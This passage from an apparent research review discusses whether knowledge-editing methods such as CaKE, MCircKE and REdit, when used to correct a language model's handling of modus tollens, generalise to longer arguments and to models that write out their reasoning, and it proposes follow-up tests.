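Both methods seem to leave general abilities largely intact. After CaKE edits, Llama 3 8B scored within a point of the original model on four general benchmarks. MCircKE changed scores on two benchmarks, one of them MMLU, by no more than 0.24 points. If Zhao and colleagues measured this in a GPT-2 model, the MMLU result is weak evidence that abilities were preserved, because such models do hardly better than guessing on it.

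### Edited rules inside longer arguments

An edited rule of inference could have the same weakness as an edited fact. Suppose an edit corrects the model's answer to the geographical example of modus tollens. The next problem adds another premise:

- If strong erosion has shaped the land, it has steep mountains.
- It has no steep mountains.
- If strong erosion has not shaped the land, the soil is deep.
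- Is the soil deep?

The correct answer is True. To reach it, the model has to infer by modus tollens that there was no strong erosion, then combine that conclusion with the third premise. An edit that acts only when the model is about to answer would come too late to help, and might push the model towards False.

The tests by Lei and colleagues don't measure this kind of generality, because they treat each template as a separate pattern. The longer problem would count only towards locality, and only if the model answered it correctly before the edit. An edit could make the model much better at using modus tollens in longer arguments without raising either score. Deeper ContextHub templates that contain modus tollens as one step would be a natural test. If edits failed it, one remedy could be to follow CaKE's approach and train on problems that use the rule at the beginning, middle and end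 of an argument.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning can avoid part of this difficulty. A model that has written "So strong erosion has not shaped the land" can use that sentence in its next step. Yao and colleagues make this point about factual questions, but note that written steps can still be inconsistent. They tested only direct answers. So did Lei and colleagues, whose models had 1 to 3 billion parameters and answered in a single word or number.

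It isn't clear that correcting a one-word answer would also change a written argument. The edit raises the probability of "False" immediately after the prompt. But a model that writes out its reasoning expresses the same inference in many different sentences, often before it gives any label. The edit could still help if it changes how the model makes the inference. If it mainly changes which label the model chooses, the model may write out the old mistake and then give the new answer.

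No one seems to have published an independent replication of REdit yet, or a test of it on models that reason at length. The closest methods are ThinkEdit, by Sun and colleagues, and *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, but neither is designed to correct one logical pattern without changing the others.

A first test could reuse the edited Qwen models and ask them for a written argument instead of only a label. Scoring the steps separately from the final label would show whether a model had started to use the rule or had only changed its answer. The unedited model should get the same prompt, because writing out the steps might correct many of the mistakes without any edit.
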